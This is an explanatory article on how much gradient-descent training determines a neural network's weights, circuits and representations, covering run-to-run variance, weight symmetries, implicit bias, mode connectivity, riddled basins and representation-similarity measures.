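# How precisely gradient training determines the internal configuration of neural networks

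## What training adjusts and what an internal configuration is

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the form of the function and a way of scoring its outputs, but they don't choose the weights one by one. They start with random weights and run a procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly until the score is good.

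Training scores a network's outputs, and many different settings of the weights produce equally good ones. We can therefore ask whether a second run of the same procedure would produce the same internal configuration, or whether the result depends partly on chance. We can also ask whether any run produces the configuration the designers had in mind. Both questions matter to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network does what it does, and to anyone who has to predict its behaviour on inputs that training never covered.

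### From input to loss

The smallest network that shows the main effects has two weights. It multiplies its input x by w₁ to get an intermediate number h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get its output ŷ, so that ŷ = w₂w₁x. Replacing x, h and ŷ with lists of numbers, and w₁ and w₂ with tables of weights, gives the two-layer linear network that Braun, Grant and Saxe analysed in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025).

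The intermediate number h is an activation. Activations change with every input, even after training has fixed the weights. Practical networks compute thousands of activations per layer and apply a simple nonlinear function between layers, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in the text. Every layer adds its result to this list, and later layers take their input from it. Researchers often examine it to find what a model has encoded.

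The loss is the score that training lowers. For a network that predicts numbers, it is usually the squared error, here ½(ŷ − y)² with y as the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In both cases the weights affect the loss only through the outputs, but many training recipes add a small penalty that depends directly on the size of the weights.

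### One gradient step

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. Gradient descent moves every weight the other way:

w ← w − η∇L

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 6, and starting weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the output is 2, the error is 2 − 6 = −4, and the loss is 8. The gradient entry for w₁ is the error times w₂x, or −4, and the entry for w₂ is the error times w₁x, or −8. A step with η = 0.1 changes w₁ to 2.4 and w₂ to 1.8, which raises the output to 4.32 and lowers the loss to about 1.41. After a few more steps, the weights settle near 2.71 and 2.21, whose product is 6. The error is then zero, so the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

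A second run starts from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Its outputs match those of the first run at every step, beginning with 2, but its weights settle near w₁ = 2.21 and w₂ = 2.71. Any two weights with a product of 6 would have given the same loss, and the pair a run ends on depends on its starting weights.

Large-scale training works mostly the same way, but each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole data set (hence "stochastic" gradient descent), common optimizers rescale the step for each weight, and training can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

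### What differs between two runs of one recipe

The recipe is everything the designer fixes: the architecture, the data, the loss, the optimizer and its schedule. It includes the rules for random choices, such as how widely the starting weights vary, but not the outcomes of those choices. A number called the seed determines the outcomes by initializing the random number generator, which the program uses to draw the starting weights and the order of the data. Some recipes also use the generator for other steps, such as cropping training images at random.

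Runs with the same seed can still differ because of rounding. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), independent runs with fixed starting weights, a fixed data order and deterministic arithmetic agreed to the last bit. The variation between ordinary runs thus comes entirely from these three sources.

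To measure how much each source contributes, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, retrained an image generator many times, varying one source and holding the others fixed. They scored each network by FID, which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. The average FID across their runs was 34.7.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
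|---|---|
| Everything the seed controls | 0.438 |
| Random noise that this kind of loss adds at each step | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| Hardware rounding only | 0.047 |

The separate contributions overlap, so fixing one source removes less variation than you would expect from its row. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a starker example in a language model of 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each estimate comes from five runs, so the small gaps between them mean little, but either source alone was clearly enough to produce most of the spread.

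A likely reason is that early training magnifies small differences. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and trained both on the same data in the same order. When they made the change early enough, the copies reliably ended in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

The networks in the rounding row scored almost identically, yet their weights typically differed by 5 to 6% relative to the overall size of the weights. Dufour and colleagues call them "genuinely different networks", though whether one agrees depends on the level at which one compares them.

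### Levels of description

"Internal configuration" can mean at least four things, from the finest description to the coarsest:

- Exact weights. Two networks match if every weight has the same value. The two toy runs above do not match.
- Weights up to symmetry. Some changes to the weights leave the output the same on every input, such as doubling w₁ while halving w₂. Two networks match if a change of this kind turns one into the other, and here the toy runs do match.
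- Representations. Two networks match if they encode inputs in the same way, for instance if the inputs that produce similar patterns of activation in one also do so in the other.
- Algorithm. Two networks match if they go through the same steps to reach the answer, whichever units carry out each step.

The input-output function is distinct from the internal configuration, since it describes what a network does and not how. Training can also determine this function on the training data while leaving it open on other inputs. Give the toy network a second input z, with its own weight v, so that ŷ = w₂(w₁x + vz), and suppose that z is 0 in every training example. The gradient entry for v is then always zero, so v keeps its initial value, which depends on the random seed. If that value is 0.3 in the first run and −0.5 in the second, both runs still output 6 on the training example. But on a new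 input with x = 1 and z = 1, the first outputs about 6.66 and the second about 4.64. A penalty on the size of the weights would have removed this difference by pulling v towards zero in both runs.

Networks can also compute the same function with different internal representations. Braun and colleagues hand-picked weights that perfectly solve a task linking items to positions in a hierarchy, while the hidden activations of the items, plotted as points, trace the outline of an elephant. This example shows that the loss allows such a solution, but not that gradient descent tends to find it. They also proved that networks with the same representations can compute different functions.

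*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives an example at the level of algorithms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One method is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, and another is to look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva hard-coded transformers for both methods and generated hundreds of variants, all at least 96% accurate, so no one could identify a network's method from its accuracy.

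Trained networks differ inside too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that tracks whether the count so far is odd or even. They replaced those units' activations with activations from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These counts depend on how often the replacement has to succeed, which was 90% of the time here. The result shows that the networks differ in their circuits, the connected components that compute the answer. It doesn't show whether they use different algorithms, because a network that spreads the answer over three units may still follow the same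 steps as one that uses two.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers who disagree about whether networks "learn the same thing" are often comparing them at different levels. It borrows three levels from the cognitive scientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical realisation of that method. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between method and realisation, so the scheme fits them imperfectly. "The same algorithm" seems to have no meaning until someone states how much detail counts.

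### Spread and aim

At any of these levels, a recipe's spread is how much its results differ from run to run, and its aim is how close they come to what the designers intended. These correspond to precision and accuracy in measurement. A recipe can do well on either one and badly on the other.

Separate training runs can all produce the same unintended result. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink was informative in the training pictures, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse. One would expect networks trained from every seed to rely on the ink. Retraining does not fix a fault like this, so the designers have to change the data or the loss.

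Training runs can also reach different solutions even when some of them find the intended one. The same paper fits a simple epidemic model, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, to simulated case counts. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. A β of 0.5 per day with a D of 5 days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, so early data cannot distinguish the two pairs. The simulation used known values, so one of the solutions that fit is correct, but gradient descent returned whichever one was near its starting guess for D. Two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

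Spread is easier to measure than aim because it only requires more runs. Measuring aim requires a statement of what the designers wanted, and they have seldom written one for the inside of a network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network evolved with people guiding the search to one trained by gradient descent to output the same picture of a skull. The networks differed dramatically inside, and the evolved one was much more orderly. It gives designers an ideal to measure aim against, but the two networks came from different procedures, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the results of either procedure would vary from seed to seed.

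### Underspecification

The epidemic model is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues named underspecification in 2020. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that score equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. The idea was older. A system of equations is underspecified when it has more unknowns than independent equations, and statisticians had already studied sets of equally good models, which they called Rashomon sets. D'Amour and colleagues contributed the argument that underspecification is a separate cause of failure in deployed systems, and they demonstrated it in practical ones.

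The group retrained a model several times, changing only the random seed, and confirmed that scores on ordinary test data stayed about the same. It then tested the networks on a different kind of input. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. All the copies share the drop in accuracy. Underspecification explains the increased variation between them, since a single fixed mismatch between training and use would have hurt every copy about equally.

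Researchers choose whether to treat such scatter as a finding or a nuisance. In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who studies a phenomenon across many seeds is already treating the details of each seed as noise, usually without saying so. This can be reasonable. If the particular neurons involved in a task change from run to run while the broader mechanism persists, a theory about neuron 347 in layer 8 describes an accident of one run. But the choice changes which question a study answers. Biderman and colleagues give the example of tracing a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. One method estimates each example's average influence if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while another estimates its influence in the actual run. The two can give different answers because examples that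 come late in training tend to have more influence. An auditor of one released model needs the second method, and must therefore explain the details of that model's seed as well.

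## Which of many equivalent weight settings a run reaches

The two toy runs in the previous section ended on different weights because every pair of weights with the right product gave the same loss. Large networks have many more ways to change their weights without changing the loss. Which of these equivalent settings a run reaches depends on the starting weights and on how the optimizer moves them.

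### Symmetries

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged because the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10^1166, and each is a separate point in weight space with the same loss. Since the starting weights of all the units come from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely, and the random seed alone determines which unit learns which function.

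Other symmetries are continuous. The common ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tripling its incoming weights and bias therefore triples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weights by three cancels the change. This works for any positive factor, so every ReLU unit adds a curve of equivalent settings. A tanh unit has a sign symmetry instead. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

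Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, have a larger symmetry. A head scores each pair of words by taking the dot product of two short lists of numbers, a query and a key. Applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves these scores unchanged. With lists of 64 numbers, these rotations have 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 degrees of freedom. Many current models encode a word's position by rotating its query and key, which leaves fewer of these symmetry rotations available. The residual stream can also differ by a rotation between runs, which matters mainly for comparing representations.

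Differences of this kind have no effect on behaviour, but they do mean that comparing two networks weight by weight reveals almost nothing.

### Flat directions that are not symmetries

Other changes to the weights leave the loss the same but alter the outputs on new inputs, as with the always-zero input in the previous section. A network with one output that fits 50,000 examples exactly must satisfy 50,000 equations. If it has a million weights, the solutions usually form a surface with 950,000 dimensions. Symmetries account for some of these dimensions, and moving along the others changes the network's outputs on new inputs.

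Duplicate units create flat directions similar to symmetries. A unit with outgoing weight a can be replaced by two units that have the same incoming weights as the original and outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a. Their contributions add up to the original one for any γ, so the loss is constant along the line traced by varying γ. Unlike the freedom to reorder units, this one exists only where two units share their incoming weights. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained very small networks from many random starts and found that 10 to 30% of them ended on such a line. Those networks had no biases, the constants that units normally add to their inputs. With biases, almost all of these endpoints disappeared.

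They also found something less benign near these lines, which they call channels to infinity. In a channel, the incoming weights of two units grow more and more alike while their outgoing weights grow without limit, one towards plus infinity and the other towards minus infinity. The pair's output is then a difference between two large and nearly equal numbers. It approaches

cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x)

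where x is the input, σ is the activation function, σ′ is its derivative, and c, w and v are constants. So the network's function settles down while its weights do not. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that a channel looks like an ordinary flat minimum, and the weights an engineer gets depend on when training stops.

In every data set that Martinelli and colleagues tried, training had a substantial probability of reaching a channel, and the probability was higher when the target function was rough. The final losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. The experiments used small regression networks with smooth activation functions, so they don't show how common channels are in a language model.

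### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

The two-weight network is simple enough to work out exactly where a run ends. Write it as f(x) = abx and train it on one example with x = 1 and y = 2. The loss is ½(ab − 2)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 2. Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously:

da/dt = −(ab − 2)b

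db/dt = −(ab − 2)a

By the chain rule, a² changes at a rate of 2a·da/dt = −2(ab − 2)ab, and b² changes at the same rate, 2b·db/dt. The difference a² − b² therefore never changes, so a run has to end at a point on the curve ab = 2 where a² − b² has its starting value.

A run from (0.1, 0.1) starts with a difference of 0 between the squared weights and ends at (1.414, 1.414). A run from (2, 0.1) starts with a difference of 3.99 and ends at (2.195, 0.911). Both networks compute 2x, but the starting difference can still be calculated from the final weights.

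Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, prove the corresponding result for two-layer linear networks of any width. For the two-weight case, they also show that the final value of a² + b² is √(D² + 4p²), where D is the starting value of a² − b² and p is the final product. For a product of 2, the balanced start gives 4, the smallest possible total, and the unbalanced one gives 5.65. Gradient flow from a balanced start therefore finds the smallest weights that fit, although the loss has no penalty for large weights. Researchers call a preference that comes from the optimizer and the starting point an implicit bias.

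The implicit bias affects only the weights when there is a single input, but with two inputs it can also affect the function. Let f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and train on one example with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and y = 2. Many values of a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ fit this example, including some that give one of the inputs no weight. If all four weights start at 0.1, gradient flow ends with a₁b₁ ≈ 0.95 and a₂b₂ ≈ 0.10, so the network relies almost entirely on x₁. If they all start at 1, it ends with a₁b₁ ≈ 0.61 and a₂b₂ ≈ 0.78.

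This happens because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input. Weights that start small have to grow a lot, so the pair attached to the larger input ends up much larger than the other pair. On a new example with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the first network outputs 0.10 and the second outputs 0.78. Both networks have zero training loss, so only the scale of the starting weights explains the difference.

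### How training loses track of its start

Real training takes finite steps, which gradually shrink the quantity that gradient flow conserves. In the two-weight network, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where η is the learning rate and e is the current error. The first run in the previous section started from weights of 2 and 1 with η = 0.1. Gradient flow would have taken it to 2.77 and 2.16, but it reached 2.71 and 2.21, which is slightly more balanced. The shrinking stopped once the error reached zero. With small random batches, the error keeps fluctuating, so the shrinking can continue for much longer.

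Large steps also make some solutions unreachable. Near the curve ab = 2, gradient descent is stable only if η(a² + b²) is less than 2. With η = 0.4, a run could settle at (1.414, 1.414), where η(a² + b²) is 1.6, but not at (2.195, 0.911), where it is 2.26, because each step there would overshoot by more than the error it was correcting.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, has a stronger effect. It adds −λa to the first equation of gradient flow and −λb to the second, where λ sets its strength. The old terms still cancel, which leaves

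d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

so a² − b² shrinks as e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, the starting difference of 3.99 falls to about 0.54 by time 100 and to about 0.01 by time 300. Runs from (0.1, 0.1) and (2, 0.1) now both approach (1.411, 1.411). The product is slightly below 2 because weight decay trades a little accuracy for smaller weights.

But a run from (−0.1, −0.1) approaches (−1.411, −1.411). Weight decay removes the imbalance between the weights but doesn't affect their shared sign, because both solutions are the same size. In larger networks, likewise, weight decay favours one rescaling of a ReLU unit over the others, but reordering units or rotating an attention head leaves the total size of the weights unchanged. Even a recipe that "forgets" its initialization in the sense of the equation above therefore produces a different ordering for each seed.

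### Forgetting in image classifiers

Das and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practical networks. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the random starting weights by a common scale, testing 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5 with ten seeds each. Their baseline was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a low learning rate of 0.001.

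With batches of 128 images, the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but their test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scales for this recipe and several others, all with the same batch size.

| Recipe | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
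| The same, with randomly cropped and flipped images | 18.9 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Tuned SGD | 0.0 |

The gap stayed at about 26 points when Das and colleagues extended the baseline from 300 passes through the data to 5,000. The tuned recipe combined a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, weight decay, and cropped and flipped images. It reached 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest scale, the only two they compared. With batches of 16, the same recipe became unstable, and runs with some seeds never fully recovered.

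These gaps reflect differences in the training recipe rather than the random seed, because the designer chooses the initialization scale. At a fixed scale, the baseline's ten seeds reached similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points at the smallest scale and 0.7 at the largest. With low-learning-rate SGD, accuracy depended strongly on the size of the starting weights but barely on their particular random values.

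Step size may explain part of the effect. These networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard size. Multiplying a normalized layer's weights by 25 therefore leaves its output the same but makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so each step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights. A run that starts at the largest scale may behave like a run with a tiny learning rate, which would fit the finding that higher learning rates and weight decay both close the gap.

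Das and colleagues explain the pattern with three running totals, which they call clocks. In these, b is the batch size, λ is the strength of weight decay, and the sums run over all the training steps:

- (1/b) Ση², for the wearing away that comes from finite steps on random batches
- λ Ση, for weight decay
- Ση, for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight

The number of passes through the data matters only through these totals. For the low-learning-rate baseline, the SGD clock reads about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, both close to zero. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reads about 4.7, and the gap falls from 22.8 points to 9.7. The weight decay clock shows a similar threshold. The gap is still 17.4 points at a reading of about 0.94, but below one point at 4.7. These readings ignore the gradual lowering of the learning rate during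 training, so the true values are smaller, but only the order of magnitude matters here.

The argument is weakest for Adam. Das and colleagues prove that rescaling the steps breaks the conservation of a² − b², but this doesn't mean that a² − b² shrinks. If an idealized Adam moves both weights of the toy network at the same speed, a − b is constant instead. A run from (2, 0.1) then ends at about (2.65, 0.75), further from balance than gradient flow would have left it. The small gap under Adam is a solid measurement, but it needs a better explanation than this clock provides. Das and colleagues offer the clocks as an organizing principle, not as a theorem about practical networks.

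The researchers measured accuracy and the overall size of the weights, but not representations or circuits. Their result shows that a well-tuned training recipe can make the initialization scale irrelevant to performance. It does not show how much the final weights depend on the seed, apart from differences due to symmetries.

### Straight lines between trained networks

One way to compare the weight settings that two training runs reach is to measure the loss along the straight line between them in weight space. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. If there is almost no barrier, the networks are linearly mode connected, and researchers usually take them to be in the same basin, or low-loss region.

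In the toy network, the straight line between two solutions can cross a loss barrier even when a zero-loss path connects them. A run from (0.1, 2) ends at (0.911, 2.195), the mirror image of the solution reached from (2, 0.1). Halfway between these solutions, both weights are 1.553, their product is 2.41 and the loss is 0.085. Yet the two networks compute the same function, and the loss is zero all along the curve ab = 2 that connects them. Rescaling one network's weights to match the other's removes the barrier. There is also a barrier between (1.414, 1.414) and (−1.414, −1.414), with a loss of 2 at the halfway point (0, 0), but no zero-loss path joins this pair because ab = 2 has two separate branches.

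Large networks resemble the mirror-image pair more than the pair with opposite signs. Research from 2018 onwards, which Kwok and colleagues review, suggested that curved low-loss paths connect most or all good solutions. Measuring the loss along a straight line between two solutions is more informative. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at different points in training, then continued training each copy with its own random data order. Copies made at the very start ended up with a barrier between them, while copies made after a short early period did not. This suggested that early training determines the basin and that later randomness only moves the network within it.

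*Git Re-Basin*, which Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues released in 2022, examined whether the barriers between separately trained networks were just a result of the order of their units. Its weight matching algorithm takes one layer at a time and pairs each unit in the first network with a unit in the second so that their incoming and outgoing weights agree as closely as possible overall. Reordering one layer changes the best pairing for its neighbours, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until nothing changes. After this alignment, some independently trained networks were linearly connected. If that held generally, training would always reach essentially the same solution, apart from the order of units.

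Later results are more mixed. Researchers found that other alignment methods lower barriers further than weight matching does, and that weight matching often brings the weights themselves only a little closer together. The most direct counterevidence comes from the pairs of almost identical copies that Kwok and colleagues trained. The units of both copies begin in the same order, so matching them should be easy, but weight matching didn't reduce the barrier at all.

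Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions and were not reordered versions of each other. They acknowledge that weight matching finds only an approximate best match, so a better one might still lower the barrier. It also searches only over orderings, so it would miss a difference in scale like the one in the toy example. But weight matching lowers barriers between networks that start from unrelated weights, so its complete failure to do so here makes reordering an unlikely explanation.

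### How small a change is enough

The same experiment measured when a run becomes committed to a basin. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% of their size at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller barrier. After the halfway point, only changes as large as 10% of the initial weights had any visible effect. Frankle's method could not have shown this, because new data orders keep disturbing the copies throughout training.

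No tested setting made the start of training stable. A slower learning-rate warmup and a wide, shallow architecture each helped, but a barrier remained even with both. Adam and weight decay made training less stable, although they reduced the effect of initialization scale in the experiments of Das and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because a training recipe can bring every run to the same accuracy while making it harder to predict which basin a run will reach. Saying that a recipe "forgets initialization" is therefore misleading without specifying which effects of initialization it removes.

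Starting from a pretrained network generally makes training much more stable, as one would expect if pretraining has already committed the network to a basin. But more pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. They suspect, but did not test, that long pretraining can make a model brittle.

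### Whether the sensitivity is a fundamental limit

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that controlling the starting weights more precisely barely helps to overcome this sensitivity, because the basins in weight space are riddled. They use "basin" to mean all the starting points from which training leads to the same destination. Normally, a starting point well inside a basin is surrounded by points of the same basin, and only those near the edge are hard to predict. In a riddled basin, a share of the points around any starting point leads to a different destination, however small the neighbourhood.

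Ly and Gong train pairs of networks whose starting weights differ by at most ε, and record the fraction f(ε) of pairs that reach different destinations. This fraction usually follows a power law, f(ε) ∝ ε^φ. If φ is 1, specifying the starting weights ten times more precisely makes the fraction ten times smaller, but if φ is close to 0, the extra precision barely reduces it.

Their cleanest case is a network with two tanh units and four weights, which they trained on eight random data points by deterministic gradient descent at a very high learning rate of 2.7. In most runs, the two units end up identical or equal and opposite, or the weights grow to infinity. Maps of the starting points show these outcomes interleaved at every magnification they tried. They also checked the conditions under which dynamical systems theory predicts riddling. One condition is that the weights move chaotically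 within the set of settings where both units are identical, while certain points in that set push nearby runs away. The measured φ was 0.080, so halving the fraction of mismatched pairs would take about 5,800 times more precision.

Ly and Gong also trained a 12-layer image classifier on handwritten digits, half of them deliberately mislabeled. Some units shrink to nothing during training, and Ly and Gong defined a run's destination by which units vanish. One map of starting points contained 1,772 destinations. The estimated exponent φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of ε. Even when the starting weights of two runs differed only in their last binary digit, 47.7% of pairs reached different destinations. Runs on an ordinary processor with deterministic arithmetic gave the same exponent, so rounding noise during training doesn't explain the result.

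These experiments are good evidence of a severe practical limit, but they do not establish a fundamental one. Ly and Gong write that for a riddled basin "no increase in precision restores reliable prediction", but the power law in their own small network contradicts the strong reading of this, since ε^0.08 goes to zero as ε does. Lebesgue's density theorem, a standard result in measure theory, implies that almost every point of any basin, even a riddled one, has a neighbourhood, possibly an extremely small one, in which nearly all the other points belong to the same basin. So f(ε) cannot stay perfectly flat down to arbitrarily small scales around a typical starting point, but it can stay flat down to the precision of a computer, which is enough to defeat prediction in practice.

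Ordinary chaos could produce the same flat curve. If training magnifies differences exponentially for long enough, differences of one part in ten billion and one part in a hundred will both reach full size before the run settles. Growth of a quarter of a percent per step would magnify a difference ten billion times in under 10,000 steps. Kwok and colleagues did not observe steady exponential growth in their networks, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but the flat curve alone doesn't show whether the cause is riddling or a long chaotic phase. Ly and Gong verified the conditions for riddling only in the four-weight network. For deep networks, they describe their evidence as consistent with riddling, which they call a "candidate organizing principle".

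Fully deterministic training takes the same path every time, so anyone can repeat a run exactly even if the basins are riddled. Riddling limits how well one can predict a run from slightly different information, such as the result of a nearly identical run.

How unpredictable training appears also depends on what counts as a different destination. Ly and Gong count two destinations if unit 3 vanishes in one network and unit 7 vanishes in another, although reordering the units might turn one network into the other. They also compared the networks' predictions, since different weights can produce the same function. Nearly half the pairs with almost identical starting weights lost different units, but the pairs disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, a figure that greater precision did not lower. The unpredictability therefore affects what the networks compute, but much less than the count of destinations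 suggests.

How reproducible the final weights are also depends on the training recipe. Ly and Gong found that at lower learning rates, both the final weights and the predictions became reproducible, but training performance was somewhat worse. They saw this trade-off in most of the configurations they tested, which included image classifiers of two architectures and a BERT language model. In their experiments, the recipes that trained best often produced the final weights that were hardest to predict.

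## Whether separate runs learn the same representations

Two runs can end with very different weights and still encode their inputs in much the same way. For example, rotating the residual stream changes every activation, but the network computes the same thing if the later layers' weights are rotated to match. Researchers therefore need measures of similarity that ignore such differences. They have proposed many, and much of the disagreement about whether networks converge comes from choosing measures that ignore different things.

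### Three ways to compare representations

Researchers feed the same inputs to each network and record the activations at a chosen layer. Each input becomes a point with one coordinate per unit. Suppose network A encodes four inputs with two units: cat at (10, 1), dog at (10, −1), car at (−10, 1) and truck at (−10, −1). The points form a rectangle 20 wide and 2 high. Network B arranges the inputs the same way, but its rectangle is 18 high. Network C's rectangle is 18 wide and 20 high.

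Nearest-neighbour overlap takes the k inputs closest to each input in each network, and averages the fraction that both networks share:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where n is the number of inputs and N(i) is the set of neighbours of input i.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes all pairs into account at once. After subtracting the average activation, it takes the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table K for each network. The score is the cosine between the two tables:

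CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩.

The Procrustes method finds the rotation R, with reflections allowed, that brings one set of points, A, as close as possible to another, B. It minimizes ‖AR − B‖², and a standard matrix factorization gives the best R directly. The last column below shows the remaining squared error as a share of the squared size of B.

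| Pair | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | CKA | Error after best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and A turned by 90° | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| A and B | 1 | 0.78 | 35% |
| B and C | 0 | 0.98 | 1% |

Rotating A by 90° leaves its first unit uncorrelated with its original values, yet all three measures give a perfect score. Between A and B, the distances change a lot but every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so only CKA and Procrustes detect the change. Between B and C, the distances barely change, but the cat's nearest neighbour switches from the dog to the car. Allowing any linear map, including stretches, would give a perfect match in every row.

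Interpreting a high similarity score also requires a baseline from untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. Random layers roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, which probably explains why untrained networks given the same inputs have similar representations. Some of the similarity between trained networks may have the same cause.

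### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and a network that predicts either of them well has to recover the structure of the world that produced both.

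They also gave reasons why training should find this shared model. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. As evidence, they gave vision models a set of images and language models the captions. The more capable the language model, the more the nearest neighbours of each caption in its representation overlapped with those of the matching image in the vision model's.

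This goes well beyond the question of whether runs with different seeds converge. If image models and text models learn the same representations, two runs of one recipe should too. But if such different models didn't converge, that would be little evidence about whether two runs with different seeds do.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that nobody agrees on what the representations converge to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring from this agreement between models that they represent reality. They argue that similar patterns of activation show that two models organize information in similar ways, but not what the activations represent. The same evidence would fit the weaker claim that large data sets lead models to similar useful structures, which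 is enough for the question of how narrowly training fixes representations.

### What survives calibration

The more serious challenge is that larger models get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed. One cause is width. For two sets of pure noise with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d), so with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs it would be about 0.8. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable because its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width and is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

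Depth has a similar effect. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers to compare, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance.

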